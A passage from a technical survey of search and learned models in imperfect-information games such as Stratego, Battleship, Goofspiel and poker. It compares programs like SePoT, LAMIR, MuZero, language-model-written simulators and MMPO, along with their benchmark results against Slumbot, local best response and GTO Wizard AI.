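Ataraxos also relies on some knowledge of Stratego beyond the rules. Its networks receive nearly 500 grids of information, some of which show which pieces have threatened, protected or run away from others. Srinivasan and colleagues' complaint about game-specific knowledge therefore applies to its inputs, but not to its search or training methods.

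### Adding CFR to a trained policy

Kubíček and colleagues' program SePoT solves a gadget game, as DeepStack does, but needs no search during training. Its policy network learns with R-NaD. A critic learns from the same games and takes both players' hidden information as input. It predicts the result if one player follows the policy and the other follows one of ten variations on it. The program also learns these variations, from the directions in which training pushes the policy.

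To search, SePoT takes these steps:

1. It lists every history in the current public state.
2. It works out its own range by asking the policy network how likely it was to take each earlier action with each possible hand or layout.
3. It uses the critic to estimate what each of the opponent's information sets is worth. These are the payoffs for staying out of the gadget game.
4. It builds a tree a few moves deep. At the edge, the opponent may choose any of the ten variations for the rest of the game, much as players in Pluribus's search choose among four strategies.
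5. It solves the tree with 800 iterations of CFR+.

Unlike DeepStack, SePoT does not need the range and values from an earlier search, because its networks can supply both at any point. It can therefore play directly from the policy network while the public state is too large to search, and start searching once enough information has become public.

Kubíček and colleagues tested SePoT against R-NaD without search, using two limits on the subgames SePoT could search: fewer than 25,000 histories and fewer than 100,000. With the higher limit, SePoT's average reward was 0.84 in 5×5 Battleships and 0.42 in 7×7 Battleships. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, those rewards correspond to winning about 92% and 71% of games. In three versions of Goofspiel, its average reward was only 0.01 to 0.04, because most of the subgames were too large to search. In Leduc poker and five-card Goofspiel, where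 the researchers could compute exploitability, SePoT was as exploitable as R-NaD or less so.

SePoT needs more of a model than Ataraxos does. Besides playing forward from the middle of a game, it has to reconstruct every history that fits the public information. In Battleships, for example, it must find every placement of both players' ships that matches the hits and misses so far. Someone has to write a procedure like this for each new game.

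### Training during the game

In their 2026 paper on test-time reinforcement learning, Kubicek and colleagues avoid both the list of histories and the restriction to one update. At each decision, their program goes on training its policy for several seconds, using games that start from the current situation. It never builds the gadget game, but trains as though the opponent had the choice of entering or staying out:

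1. A belief network draws a hidden state.
2. The program plays from there to the end of the game, using its current policy for both sides.
3. It compares two values for the opponent: entering the subgame, estimated from this play, and staying out, which a critic estimates from the original policy.
4. A small temporary network uses the comparison to learn how often the opponent should enter.
5. The program updates its policy, giving the game less weight if the opponent would rarely enter. If the probability of entering is 10%, the game counts a tenth as much.

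The belief network has to produce hidden states with the frequencies a gadget game requires, which depend on chance and the program's own actions but not on the opponent's. Self-play gives different frequencies, since the opponent's choices affect which states come up. Suppose player 1 in Kuhn poker holds the Queen and faces a bet. In equilibrium self-play, player 2 then has the King three times as often as the Jack. Training therefore weights each Jack three times as heavily, which makes the two cards equally likely. The temporary network then sets how often player 2 enters with each.

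The program keeps its changes to the policy from one decision to the next and updates the belief network to match. After the game, it returns to the original policy. In early experiments without this reset, training for one situation made play worse in others, because the same network handles all of them.

Kubicek and colleagues also tested simpler versions without the gadget, which assume that both players have followed the original policy so far. They measured exploitability in Leduc poker, five-card Goofspiel and a tiny version of Battleship, starting from nearly untrained, half-trained and fully trained policies. Every method improved the highly exploitable policies, and the gadget version improved them most. But with the fully trained policies in Leduc and Goofspiel, the gadget version slightly increased exploitability. The guarantee for gadget games assumes that they are solved exactly,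 which a few seconds of noisy training did not achieve.

In large versions of Battleship, programs that trained during the game won more than 80% of the time against a separately trained policy. That policy had the same amount of extra training time at each decision but used it on games from the opening position, so the advantage came from focusing training on the current situation, not from training longer.

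The single update that Ataraxos uses brought only a small gain in the same Battleship tests. This does not show that Ataraxos would improve with longer training at each move, because the tests used different trained policies and allowed 10 or 30 seconds per decision. The method also plays every training game to the end, which would be slow in Stratego, where Ataraxos's self-play games averaged almost 1,300 moves. Kubicek and colleagues suggest stopping the training games early as a next step.

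### How much can search make a policy worse?

Without a gadget game, the only protection is the pull towards a magnet. Kubicek and colleagues prove that if a program solves a game with a fixed magnet, the exploitability of the solution is at most

ε + ‖R‖ √(4ε/η)

Here ε is the exploitability of the magnet (counting both players), ‖R‖ is the largest payoff in the game, and η is the strength of the pull. The pull penalizes players for moving away from the magnet. If the magnet is already close to equilibrium, they have little to gain by moving, so they cannot move far. The two players' KL divergences from the magnet add up to at most ε/η. A standard inequality then bounds how much the probabilities can change, and multiplying that bound by the largest payoff bounds the effect on exploitability.

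If ε is 0.01, η is 0.1 and ‖R‖ is 1, the bound is

0.01 + √(0.04/0.1) ≈ 0.64

The policy after search could therefore be 64 times as exploitable as the magnet without violating the bound. To bring the bound down to 0.05, η would have to be 25, and with a pull that strong the search could hardly change anything. Starting from a better policy, with ε 100 times smaller, would make the second term only ten times smaller, because that term scales with the square root of ε.

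The bound is a worst case, and search often does far better. It applies to solving the whole game. When a program solves a subgame by assuming that the opponent has followed the original policy, the bound limits exploitability only within that subgame, and an opponent who played differently earlier can exploit the program by more than the bound.

In the modified Matching Pennies, suppose player 1's equilibrium policy is to choose Heads two-thirds of the time, and player 1 believes that player 2 has chosen Heads with probability 0.7. Under that belief, Heads is worth 0.7 and Tails 0.6. With η at 0.1 and the original policy as the magnet, player 1 moves to 84% Heads. If the belief is right, the gap between player 1's winnings and the best possible falls from 0.033 to 0.016. But in the full game, player 2 can choose Tails every time, so player 1's exploitability rises from 0 to 0.36.

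The theorem, like the convergence proof for magnetic mirror descent, does not cover policies that give probabilities for one decision at a time, as networks do. It also assumes that training has reached the solution, and a few seconds of sampled play may not be enough to reach it.

### What these searches still need

| Program | Source of hidden states | Must list every history in the public state | Starts play in the middle of a game |
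|---|---|---|---|
| Ataraxos | belief network | no | yes |
| SePoT | the rules | yes | yes |
| Test-time reinforcement learning | belief network | no | yes |

An agent with a belief network doesn't have to list hidden states, but it still has to simulate what happens next. Ataraxos performs 1,000 play-outs for each move, and the values it calculates would be wrong if its simulator resolved battles between pieces incorrectly.

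Small differences from the real rules can be harmless, at least in training. Sokota and colleagues trained Ataraxos on games that ended in a draw after 100 moves without a battle, although the limit in the match against Niemeijer was 200. The shorter limit produced a stronger policy, perhaps because it discouraged aimless moves.

In some games, an episode-only simulator would in principle be enough for search. Stratego and Battleship have no chance events, so a program that controls both sides can reach any position by replaying the moves from the start. This is slower than resetting the board to that position, but the result is the same. Replaying moves does not work in poker, because the program would also have to choose which cards are dealt.

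If no simulator is available during play, a program can still use its trained policy without search. This can be enough to beat top players. In Barrage Stratego, Ataraxos's policy alone beat the players ranked third and fourth in the world, by 36 wins to 12 and 29 to 17.

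## Can the model be learned or written automatically?

MuZero, the successor to AlphaZero, learns a model of a game by playing it and then searches with that model. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, describe three networks:

- The *representation network* turns what the program has observed so far into a list of numbers, its internal state.
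- The *dynamics network* takes an internal state and an action, and predicts the reward and the next internal state.
- The *prediction network* takes an internal state, and predicts which move the program will choose and who will win.

To train its networks, MuZero picks a position from a stored game and runs the dynamics network five steps forward, using the actions the players took. At each step, it compares the predicted reward with the real one, the predicted move with the result of its search, and the predicted winner with the result of the game. The internal state doesn't have to resemble the board, so the networks can leave out whatever doesn't affect these predictions.

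MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly surpassed it in Go, even though AlphaZero was given the rules. According to a footnote in the MuZero paper, the method does not directly address games like poker.

### Why MuZero's search does not work in poker

MuZero's search starts from a single internal state that summarises all the program's observations, which in poker would include its own cards. Suppose player 2 in Kuhn poker holds the Jack and player 1 has checked. If every continuation in the search begins with player 2 holding the Jack, the search will compute player 1's replies as if player 1 knew player 2's card. It would predict that player 1 calls any bet, so the program would never bluff. If player 2 held the King instead, the search would predict that player 1 always folds to a bet, so betting would look no better than checking.

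Kubíček and Lisý make the same point about a hold'em player with two Kings. A sound search has to cover the whole public state, so a learned model must represent both players' information sets and predict how they change together.

A program could avoid this by treating the opponent as a source of random events. *Vector Quantized Models for Planning* (2021) did this in chess, and its method clearly outperformed a version of MuZero that learned from recorded games. In poker, however, such a program would look for the best reply to the habits of the recorded players. If those players never bluffed, it would learn to fold the Queen to every bet, and a new opponent could exploit that.

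### Learning the probabilities of random events

MuZero's dynamics network also predicts only one next state for each action, which can be misleading when the outcome depends on chance. Suppose a player can pay 1.5 chips to see a card, which is red half the time. The player can then quit, or make a bet that wins 2 chips on red and loses 2 on black. In the recorded games, the player bet only when the card was red. A model trained on the actions but not the card learns that paying and then betting always wins 2 chips, for a profit of half a chip. But even a player who bets only on red wins 1 chip on average, and so loses half a chip overall after paying to see the card.

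*Causally Correct Partial Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) explains this kind of error but reports that MuZero did surprisingly well in random environments. One reason is that its search mostly examines actions its policy already favours.

*Planning in Stochastic Environments with a Learned Model* (Antonoglou et al., 2022) describes Stochastic MuZero, which represents chance explicitly by splitting each step in two. The player's action first leads to an *afterstate*, such as a backgammon board after a move but before the next dice roll. The model then predicts the probability of each random outcome, and the search samples one. This requires five networks instead of MuZero's three. Stochastic MuZero matched or exceeded the best earlier programs in backgammon and the number puzzle 2048, and played Go as well as MuZero. According to *On Reinforcement Learning for the Game of 2048* (2022),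 it averaged about 510,000 points in 2048, which is comparable to other learning programs.

The player can see every random outcome in these games. In a poker deal, however, each player sees something different, so a model would have to predict both the cards and who sees them.

### LAMIR's model of both players

Kubíček and Lisý's program is LAMIR, short for Learned Abstract Model for Imperfect-information Reasoning. It learns a model of games that have hidden information but no chance events. Its basic model also has three networks:

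- The representation network turns one player's information set into a *code*, which is a list of numbers like MuZero's internal state.
- The dynamics network takes both players' codes and both players' actions. It predicts both players' next codes, the reward, and whether the game has ended.
- The legal-actions network takes one player's code and predicts which actions that player may take.

During training, a simulator plays complete games and provides both players' information sets, their legal actions and the rewards. From each position, LAMIR runs the dynamics network forward to the end of the game, using the actions that were played. It then adds up the errors in predicting the legal actions, the rewards, whether the game has ended, and the players' codes. The target for each predicted code is the code that the representation network gives to the information set that actually came next.

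MuZero has no counterpart to the error for codes. LAMIR needs it because a player must use the same strategy in every history of an information set. If the dynamics network gave those histories different codes, the player in the search would in effect see hidden information.

### Grouping information sets

A public state can contain too many information sets to search, so LAMIR sorts each player's information sets into at most L classes. In hold'em, for example, L classes would replace the 1,326 private hands. One network proposes the classes for each public state, and another assigns each real information set to one of them.

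The classes depend on which information sets count as similar. Kubíček and Lisý tried comparing the legal actions, the strategy of a policy that R-NaD trains at the same time, and the player's past actions. For each information set in a training game, LAMIR moves the classes towards it, and the most similar class moves the most. These comparisons are possible in any game, unlike the hand-made measures of poker strength that DeepStack's groups relied on.

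### Searching the learned model

At each decision, LAMIR uses its networks to build a tree one step deep. The result beyond that step depends on how both players continue, so LAMIR lets each player choose among ten variations on the R-NaD strategy, much as SePoT does for the opponent. A value network predicts the result for each of the 100 pairings. LAMIR then runs 1,000 iterations of CFR+ on the tree, finds the class that contains its real information set, and plays the strategy for that class. Its next search uses a gadget game, with the ranges and values from the previous search.

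If each player has at most |A| actions, a tree of depth D has at most

L² · |A|^(2D) · T²

end points, where T is the number of variations. There are L² pairs of classes, |A|² pairs of actions at each step and T² pairs of variations. In the large experiments, L was 20, D was 1 and T was 10. When each player has ten cards left in Goofspiel, the limit is therefore 400 × 100 × 100 = 4 million end points. That is feasible, whereas some decisions in the full game involve more than 10^18 possible states. Searching one step deeper would raise the limit to 400 million.

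The number of actions therefore still matters a great deal. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes Sampled MuZero, a variant for games without hidden information that searches only a sample of the actions, but LAMIR has no equivalent.

### LAMIR's results

Kubíček and Lisý first measured exploitability in two small games, five-card Goofspiel and Oshi-Zumo. In Oshi-Zumo, players secretly bid coins to push a wrestler towards the opponent's edge of the board. With enough classes, LAMIR was less exploitable than the R-NaD policy trained alongside it. The largest public state in Oshi-Zumo has 625 information sets, but five classes based on legal actions were enough to model the game perfectly. In Goofspiel, LAMIR learned to give each of up to 30 information sets its own class. Its remaining exploitability came mainly from small errors in the predicted rewards.

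In larger versions of Goofspiel, LAMIR played against separately trained R-NaD policies that had learned from the same number of games, 3 million. The table shows how often LAMIR won:

| Classes based on | 10 cards | 13 cards | 15 cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal actions | 54.5% | 60.7% | 80.5% |
| R-NaD strategy | 61.6% | 58.3% | 61.8% |

LAMIR won more than half the games in every case, so a learned model can be good enough to make search worthwhile. The size of the advantage is less certain. The published margins of error are below 0.4 percentage points, about what luck alone would produce over 100,000 games, so they probably don't reflect differences between training runs. Each entry had only three runs of LAMIR, and the 80.5% is far from the other results. R-NaD played without search, and nobody can calculate exploitability in games this large.

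### What LAMIR cannot do

LAMIR is not designed for poker, because its dynamics network cannot represent a random card. Kubíček and Lisý tested it in Leduc poker, but used the real rules to deal the cards during search. With six classes, one for each possible private card, LAMIR learned the underlying game. With five classes, it still outperformed R-NaD, but it did worse with fewer. Three classes should have been enough, since suits don't matter in Leduc.

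Training also requires a simulator that reveals both players' information after each move, so LAMIR could not learn this way from games against strangers. The simulator is episode-only, however, so LAMIR needs less access to the game than DeepStack does.

Grouping can also undermine CFR's convergence guarantee, because the learned game may lack perfect recall, as Libratus's simplified game did. CFR still converges in some games without perfect recall, including the grouped versions of Goofspiel and Oshi-Zumo. Kubíček and Lisý note that this does not extend to Battleships, Stratego or chess with hidden pieces.

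In a further simplification, the experiments' dynamics network first predicted the next public state from the current one and the players' actions, without using their private information. This works in Goofspiel, where the cards played determine who wins each prize, but would not work in Stratego, where the result of a battle depends on the pieces' hidden identities.

### Simulators written by language models

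A language model can also write a simulator as an ordinary computer program. In *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025) gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro the rules of a game in English and recordings of five games between players who moved at random. Gemini then wrote Python functions for the legal actions, the effect of each action, the probabilities of chance events, what each player sees, and the payoffs. If these functions are correct, together they form a perfect model.

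The researchers turned every recorded move into automatic tests, such as checking that the program produces the same next position and legal actions as the recording. When a test failed, Gemini received the error message and tried again, up to 500 times. The system kept several versions of the program and usually improved one that had passed many tests or had rarely been revised.

For games with hidden information, Gemini also wrote an *inference function*, which takes what one player has seen and done and returns a complete history that could have produced it, including the hidden cards. To check the function, the system replays that history in the simulator and compares what the player would have seen with what the player actually saw. A history that passes is possible, but the test does not show whether the function produces each possible history with the right probability.

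In the "open deck" version of the experiment, the recordings included all the hidden information. In the "closed deck" version, they contained only one player's observations and actions, so the system could check only that the inferred histories reproduced those observations and that the program ran without errors. A program could in principle pass both checks with a made-up game that happens to produce the right observations, but the written rules make this less likely.

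### Results in Leduc poker and gin rummy

Gemini easily wrote a simulator for Leduc poker. With an open deck, it needed an average of 4.4 attempts. On new games, the simulator predicted 99.8% of moves correctly, and every inferred history fitted the observations. With a closed deck, 97% of the inferred histories did.

To choose its actions, the program used *information set Monte Carlo tree search*. Each of 1,000 simulations draws a possible hidden history and plays forward from it, and the search averages the results over histories that the player to move cannot tell apart. The table shows the average number of chips won per game in Leduc, combining the results from both seats:

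| Opponent | Open deck | Closed deck |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, choosing actions directly | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| The same search with the correct rules | −0.2 | −0.4 |
| A player who acts at random | 1.0 | 1.3 |

The program played 100 games from each seat, and a player can win or lose up to 13 chips in one game, so differences of half a chip could easily be luck. Lehrach and colleagues also note the high variance. The results suggest that the written simulator was nearly as useful as the real rules, but not that the program played poker well. Every simulation uses the program's real cards, so the simulated opponent can adapt its replies to cards that a real opponent could not see. A search over the whole public state avoids this problem. The researchers did not measure exploitability.

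They also used the simulators to train policies with PPO against an opponent that moved at random. In Leduc, the resulting policy tied with Gemini and lost to the search program. A written simulator can therefore be used to train a model-free learner as well as to run a search.

Gin rummy, which has complicated scoring, was much harder. After 500 attempts, the open-deck simulator predicted about 75% of moves correctly, and 54% of the inferred histories fitted the observations. With a closed deck, only 10% of the histories fitted. The open-deck program forfeited 94% of its games against the same search with the correct rules, by crashing or attempting an illegal move. It beat Gemini only because Gemini forfeited almost every game.

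Inferring hidden histories was also the hardest task for the small language models that Serapio, Prakash and colleagues (2026) trained in *Distilling Game Code World Model Generation into Lightweight Large Language Models*. They used four levels of tests:

1. The program compiles and contains all the required functions.
2. It follows basic rules in 100 random games, such as offering at least one legal action until the game ends.
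3. It reproduces about five example games that a larger language model derived from the rules.
4. Its inferred histories match what the player saw.

Training raised a three-billion-parameter model's score from 8.5% to 14.4% on the third level, but only from 3.3% to 5.3% on the fourth. Some of its programs contained a comment that the inference function was too difficult, followed by a simplified version. Serapio and colleagues did not test how well a search would play using these simulators.

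### How a wrong probability changes a decision

A small error in a model can lead to the wrong action. Suppose player 1 in Kuhn poker has checked with the Queen and faces a bet. Player 2 bets with every King and half of all Jacks. A program learns the card probabilities from a few deals and concludes that, when player 1 has the Queen, player 2 is dealt the King two-thirds of the time, although the true figure is half.

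| | Correct model | Learned model |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a King before the bet | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Chance of a King after the bet | 2/3 | 4/5 |
| Average result of calling | −2/3 chip | −6/5 chips |
| Result of folding | −1 chip | −1 chip |
| Better action | call | fold |

Each mistaken fold costs an average of a third of a chip. The program makes this mistake whenever the model's estimate of the chance of a King, before the bet, is above 60%. If the program estimated this chance by counting Kings in 20 deals, it would make the mistake about 13% of the time, compared with about 2% for 100 deals. As in the game with a second King in the deck, searching for longer would not correct the mistake.

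An inference function can cause the opposite mistake even if the simulator is perfect. If it draws the King and the Jack equally often after a bet, calling appears to break even, so the program always calls with the Queen. Against a player who never bluffs, each call would lose 2 chips, while folding would lose only 1. The function would still pass Lehrach and colleagues' tests, because both cards are possible given what player 1 has seen.

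Model error may also limit how much a program gains from searching. Schrittwieser and colleagues found that MuZero played Go as well as a program with a perfect model, even when it searched for 10 seconds per move, about a hundred times longer than in training. In Atari games, its scores stopped improving after about 100 simulations per move, perhaps because the learned model was less accurate there.

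### Errors that tests miss

A simulator can pass every test and still cause the player using it to lose games. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (Aguilar Martín, 2026) demonstrates this with a small chess-like game that has an unusual rule: if neither side has captured the other's general after 100 moves, the player with more pieces wins. This rule decides only 2.5% of random games but about half of games between competent players.

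If *r* is the share of random games in which a rule matters, the chance that N random test games all miss it is

(1 − r)^N

With *r* at 2.5% and 40 test games, that is about 36%. A program whose simulator lacked the rule scored 40.4% against one whose simulator had it, compared with 49.5% when both had it. Yet the simulator without the rule was correct for more than 98% of the positions its search visited.

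Showing the language model more examples did not solve the problem. Aguilar Martín left the rule out of the written description, had two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 write simulators, and tested each simulator against up to 200 recorded games at a time. None of the 120 simulators included the rule, even though it had usually decided some of the test games. At first, the models were given little of this evidence, because the prompt included only the first 30 recorded moves and the error messages left out the correct results. When the error messages included the correct results, all 12 new simulators still lacked the rule. When the description included the rule, the model wrote it correctly on the first attempt. Newer models may do better, but the method as tested still depends on somebody writing down the rules, if only in English.

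A simulator of a game with hidden information can also be wrong about what the players see, even if it gets every move right. In a version of tic-tac-toe with hidden marks, Aguilar Martín left out the rule about hiding them, and the resulting simulator predicted every move correctly but only 2% of the players' observations.

Poker seems relatively easy to test with random games. Long sequences of raises are more common in random play than in good play, so random games cover most of the situations that matter. In Leduc poker, the situations that 8,000 random games would be expected to miss make up about 0.013% of near-equilibrium play. Lehrach and colleagues used five recorded games, which can include at most 40 of Leduc's 936 information sets, so their simulator's accuracy probably depends a lot on the written rules and on what Gemini had already learned about the game.

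Other games can be much harder to test. Aguilar Martín built one, called Beacon, in which random players almost always lose before the final round. In that round, each player has to guess a hidden fact about the other. A hand-written inference function that was wrong only in the final round passed all 8,156 checks from 2,000 random games, but lost every game against a competent opponent. Replacing one of the random games with a game between competent players exposed the error. But those players searched with a correct version of the rules, which a program learning its model would not have. Such a program would have to play the real game with its own imperfect model and check the model against the results.

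## Which approach plays better poker?

Most of the programs described so far have never played each other. The main computer poker competition ended in 2018, around the time programs first beat the best humans at no-limit hold'em. Researchers have since compared programs indirectly, mostly by playing them against Slumbot, which won the last competition, and an exploiter called *local best response* (LBR).

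### Slumbot and local best response

Eric Jackson's program Slumbot computes a strategy for a simplified version of hold'em in advance and looks up its actions during play. Anyone has been able to play it online since 2021. *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026) points out that the simplified game leaves Slumbot open to exploitation. A program that beats it by a wide margin may be very strong, or may just happen to play in a way that Slumbot handles badly.

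LBR is not an ordinary opponent, because it can look up the agent's complete strategy. Kubíček, Lisý and Sandholm (2026), in *Regularized Policy Gradient with Learned Mixtures of Gaussians*, describe how it chooses an action:

1. It computes the agent's range, which is the exact probability of each private hand given how the agent has played.
2. It estimates what each of its own actions would earn if both players only checked from then on.
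3. It takes the action with the highest estimate.

Suppose the agent bets 1,000 chips into a pot of 1,000 in the last betting round. Calling costs 1,000 chips and can win 2,000, so LBR calls if its hand beats more than a third of the agent's range. If its hand beats 40% of the range, calling earns an average of 0.4 × 2,000 − 0.6 × 1,000 = 200 chips. An agent that bluffs too often will therefore lose to LBR, even if LBR never bets.

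LBR's winnings are only a lower bound on exploitability. The assumption in step 2 prevents LBR from planning a bluff over several rounds, so a true best response could win much more. LBR can also lose, which a true best response never does on average if the players take both seats in turn. If an agent beats LBR, LBR has found no weakness in it, and a larger margin doesn't show that the agent is less exploitable.

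The results also depend on which actions the researchers allow LBR to take. It tends to win more when it only checks and calls in the first two rounds, since this gives the agent more chances to make mistakes before LBR starts choosing its actions.

### How many hands does a comparison need?

Luck affects poker results so strongly that short matches reveal little. The agent in Kubíček and colleagues' paper, MMPO, won 13.5 ± 36.7 mbb/hand against Slumbot over 900,000 hands. If the error is a 95% interval, like those in the paper's graphs, the standard deviation of a single hand is

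36.7 / 1.96 × √900,000 ≈ 17,800 mbb

or about 18 big blinds. DeepStack's unadjusted results against professionals imply a similar figure, about 24.

An edge of 50 mbb/hand is what a professional aims for. To shrink the 95% interval to ±50, a match needs

(1.96 × 17,800 / 50)² ≈ 490,000 hands

Even then, a program whose true edge is exactly 50 would get a statistically significant result only half the time. To raise that to 80%, researchers must replace 1.96 with 2.8, which gives a required sample of about 990,000 hands.

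AIVAT uses the rules of poker to remove luck from results. Provost and colleagues report that it cuts the standard deviation to a third, so a match needs a ninth as many hands, or about 110,000. Without this correction, a match of 10,000 hands has a 95% interval of about ±350 mbb/hand.

### Programs that search

Moravčík and colleagues tested DeepStack against LBR rather than against Slumbot. A version of LBR that could only fold or call lost 428 ± 87 mbb/hand to DeepStack but won 522 ± 50 against the 2016 version of Slumbot. In another test, LBR checked and called for two rounds, and could then fold, call, bet the pot or go all-in. It lost 383 ± 219 to DeepStack but won 4,020 ± 115 against Slumbot, which would have lost only 750 by folding every hand.

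ReBeL beat Slumbot by 45 ± 5 mbb/hand and the second version of LBR by 881 ± 94. Student of Games beat Slumbot by only 7 ± 3, although it won 434 ± 9 against the version of LBR that folds or calls.

Supremus (2020) refined DeepStack's method with faster CFR and better-trained value networks. It beat Slumbot by 176 ± 44. Its developers also rebuilt the original DeepStack, and their copy lost to Slumbot. The copy may not match the original exactly, but the result shows that success against LBR doesn't guarantee success against Slumbot.

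The largest win comes from GTO Wizard AI, a commercial program that poker players use for study. "GTO" stands for "game-theory optimal", the players' term for equilibrium strategy. The program uses neural networks trained by self-play and searches for an equilibrium during the hand. Provost and colleagues report that in 2022 it beat Slumbot by 194 ± 41 over 150,000 hands.

All of these programs search with the exact rules of poker, but their results against Slumbot range from 7 to 194 mbb/hand, so having a perfect model doesn't by itself determine how well a program plays.

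### Agents without search

Gruslys and colleagues trained ARMAC, which learns from complete plays, on a version of no-limit hold'em in which players can only fold, call, bet the pot or go all-in. ARMAC beat two versions of LBR but lost by 460 ± 20 mbb/hand to a third, which can only fold or call. The 2016 Slumbot lost to this third version by a similar amount, while DeepStack and Student of Games both beat that version. Losing to an opponent that never bets suggests that ARMAC's bets revealed too much about its cards, or that it bluffed at the wrong rate.

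AlphaHoldem (2022) is a stronger example. It learned by self-play with a variant of PPO in three days on one computer, and it chooses each action in a few milliseconds without search. It beat Slumbot by 112 ± 16 mbb/hand over 100,000 hands, according to Wizwand's *Heads-up No-Limit Hold'em Poker on Slumbot benchmark agent*, a web page that collects published scores.

That margin of error is surprisingly small. With a standard deviation of 18 big blinds, 100,000 hands should give a 95% interval of about ±110, seven times as wide as the one listed. Either the published figure relies on some method of removing luck, or its interval is too narrow. At ±110, the win would be barely significant.

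PokerGPT and SpinGPT, the two programs above AlphaHoldem on that page, have the same problem. Both are language models trained specifically for poker. PokerGPT is first with 158 ± 49, but it played only 10,000 hands.

### How MMPO learns its bet sizes

Unlike most poker programs, Magnetic Mixture Policy Optimization (MMPO) learns its own bet sizes. For each decision, its network outputs probabilities for eight options: fold, check or call, go all-in, and five bell curves over bet sizes.

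The program picks one of the eight options. If it picks a curve, it draws a number from that curve, multiplies the number by the size of the pot, and rounds the result to a legal bet. Suppose the pot is 20 chips and the program picks a curve centred on 0.6. If it draws 0.63, the result is 12.6 chips, which it rounds to 13.

The curves' centres start between a third of the pot and three times the pot. Training then adjusts both the curves and the probabilities of choosing them. If bets slightly above a curve's centre earn more than expected, the centre moves up. If the curve does badly overall, the program chooses it less often. Training also pulls the strategy towards an earlier one, as in magnetic mirror descent, which keeps self-play from cycling through the same strategies. Kubíček and colleagues had to make this pull ten times weaker for the curves than for the choice among options, because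 otherwise the bet sizes hardly changed.

Several curves are necessary because good play may mix small and large bets. A single curve covering both would mostly produce medium bets.

In early runs, MMPO kept improving against its older versions but got much worse against Slumbot. It had stopped making certain bets, so it no longer practised answering them. The researchers fixed this by making it choose an option at random 1% of the time and by limiting how unlikely any option could become. Programs that search avoid some of this problem because they can work out a reply to an unexpected bet during play.

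The final agent trained for four days on a single H200 graphics processor. It uses no search and does not group similar hands. Beyond the rules, its design uses poker knowledge mainly to measure bets as fractions of the pot and to choose where the bell curves start.

MMPO won 13.5 ± 36.7 mbb/hand against Slumbot, so its true win rate could plausibly be anywhere from −23 to +50 mbb/hand. Slumbot's server also reports how Slumbot would have done against itself with the same cards. MMPO did 28.2 mbb/hand better than that, which suggests that its cards were slightly worse than average. The paper gives no margin of error for the 28.2 figure, so the safest description is that MMPO is about level with Slumbot.

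### The sign of MMPO's result against LBR

Kubíček and colleagues also report a "local best response value" of −1,622.7 ± 158.9 for the final agent, without saying whose winnings this measures. The two readings lead to opposite conclusions:

- If the number is MMPO's winnings, LBR won 1,622.7 mbb/hand. MMPO would then be highly exploitable, losing more than twice as much as a player who folds every hand.
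- If the number is LBR's winnings, LBR lost by that amount, nearly twice as much as it lost to ReBeL. The test would then have found no weakness in MMPO.

The paper supports both readings to some extent. It introduces LBR as a lower bound on exploitability, so the LBR results would normally be the exploiter's winnings. But it plots them together with the Slumbot results, which are MMPO's winnings, as MMPO's "head-to-head performance".

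The first reading seems more likely. ARMAC and the 2016 Slumbot, which also play without search, each lost to at least one version of LBR, and it would be surprising if four days of training produced an agent that beat LBR by far more than ReBeL did. LBR used the same actions here as when it lost 383 to DeepStack and won 4,020 against the 2016 Slumbot, so on the first reading MMPO would be much easier to exploit than DeepStack but much harder than that version of Slumbot. But the figure can't count as evidence for either side until the authors confirm its sign.

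### Language models

General-purpose language models have read a great deal about poker, but nobody designed them to play it. In March 2026, Provost and colleagues published results for 14 of them against GTO Wizard AI, with 5,000 hands per model. The models received a description of the hand in words and had no calculators or other tools. AIVAT removed much of the luck. The best model from each company scored as follows, converted to mbb/hand:

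- GPT-5.3 with extra-high reasoning (OpenAI): −160 ± 30
- Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic): −204 ± 86
- Gemini 3 Pro (Google): −301 ± 75
- Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot): −414 ± 125
- Grok 4 (xAI): −600 ± 151

GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, lost 1,362 mbb/hand. A program that folded whenever it could lost only 646.

The models made some very basic mistakes. GPT-5.3 misread its own cards in about 2% of hands, usually by confusing cards of the same suit with cards of different suits. The models also varied their actions too little. When an opponent raised before the flop, GPT-5.3 raised again only with its very best hands, so a careful opponent could guess what it held.

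The benchmark probably understates how much a model can lose through such habits, because GTO Wizard AI doesn't adapt to its opponents. It profits when a model takes an action that is never correct, but not when a model takes a reasonable action too often. Similarly, an equilibrium opponent wins nothing extra from the Kuhn poker player who never bluffs.

Li, Wang and Huang (2026), in *PokerSkill*, tested newer models against the same program in April and May 2026. They also tried giving the models rules written by experienced players, such as how many rounds of betting a hand of a given strength can support. Before each decision, ordinary code classifies the cards and the betting, looks up the relevant advice, and removes actions that are unreasonable under the rules. The language model then chooses among the remaining actions.

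| Player | Without the rules | With the rules |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | −132 ± 25 | −57 ± 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −204 ± 44 | −80 ± 29 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −170 ± 28 | −87 ± 64 |
| No language model | | −132 ± 19 |

The errors are standard errors, so the improvement is statistically significant for GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.6 but not for Opus 4.7. In the last row, code took the first action the rules allowed, and it did as well as GPT-5.5 alone. Only GPT-5.5 clearly did better than this code when it used the rules.

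Li and colleagues' method depends indirectly on a perfect model of poker, because the players who wrote its rules had learned from solvers that use one. Li and colleagues describe the method as needing neither training nor solvers, but that is true only while it plays.

*Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) had language models play each other instead. Ten models available in February 2026 each played 20,000 hands against every opponent. They played each set of 100 hands twice, with the seats and cards swapped the second time. They saw both players' cards after every hand and could look back over up to 99 earlier hands, so they had a chance to adapt. GPT-5.2 came out ahead of every opponent. The results show which models were better at poker, but not how any of them would do against a specialised program. Stronger models have come out since all three of these tests.

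### The results side by side

The table shows results in mbb/hand. A positive number means the system in the first column won. "SE" is the standard error, and a 95% interval extends about two standard errors on each side of the result. A dash marks a missing figure.

| System | Access in training | Access in play | Poker-specific knowledge | Result | Error | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
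| DeepStack | perfect model | perfect model | groups of hands, bet sizes | +383 against LBR | ±219 (95%) | over 175 core-years, plus half a year on a graphics processor |
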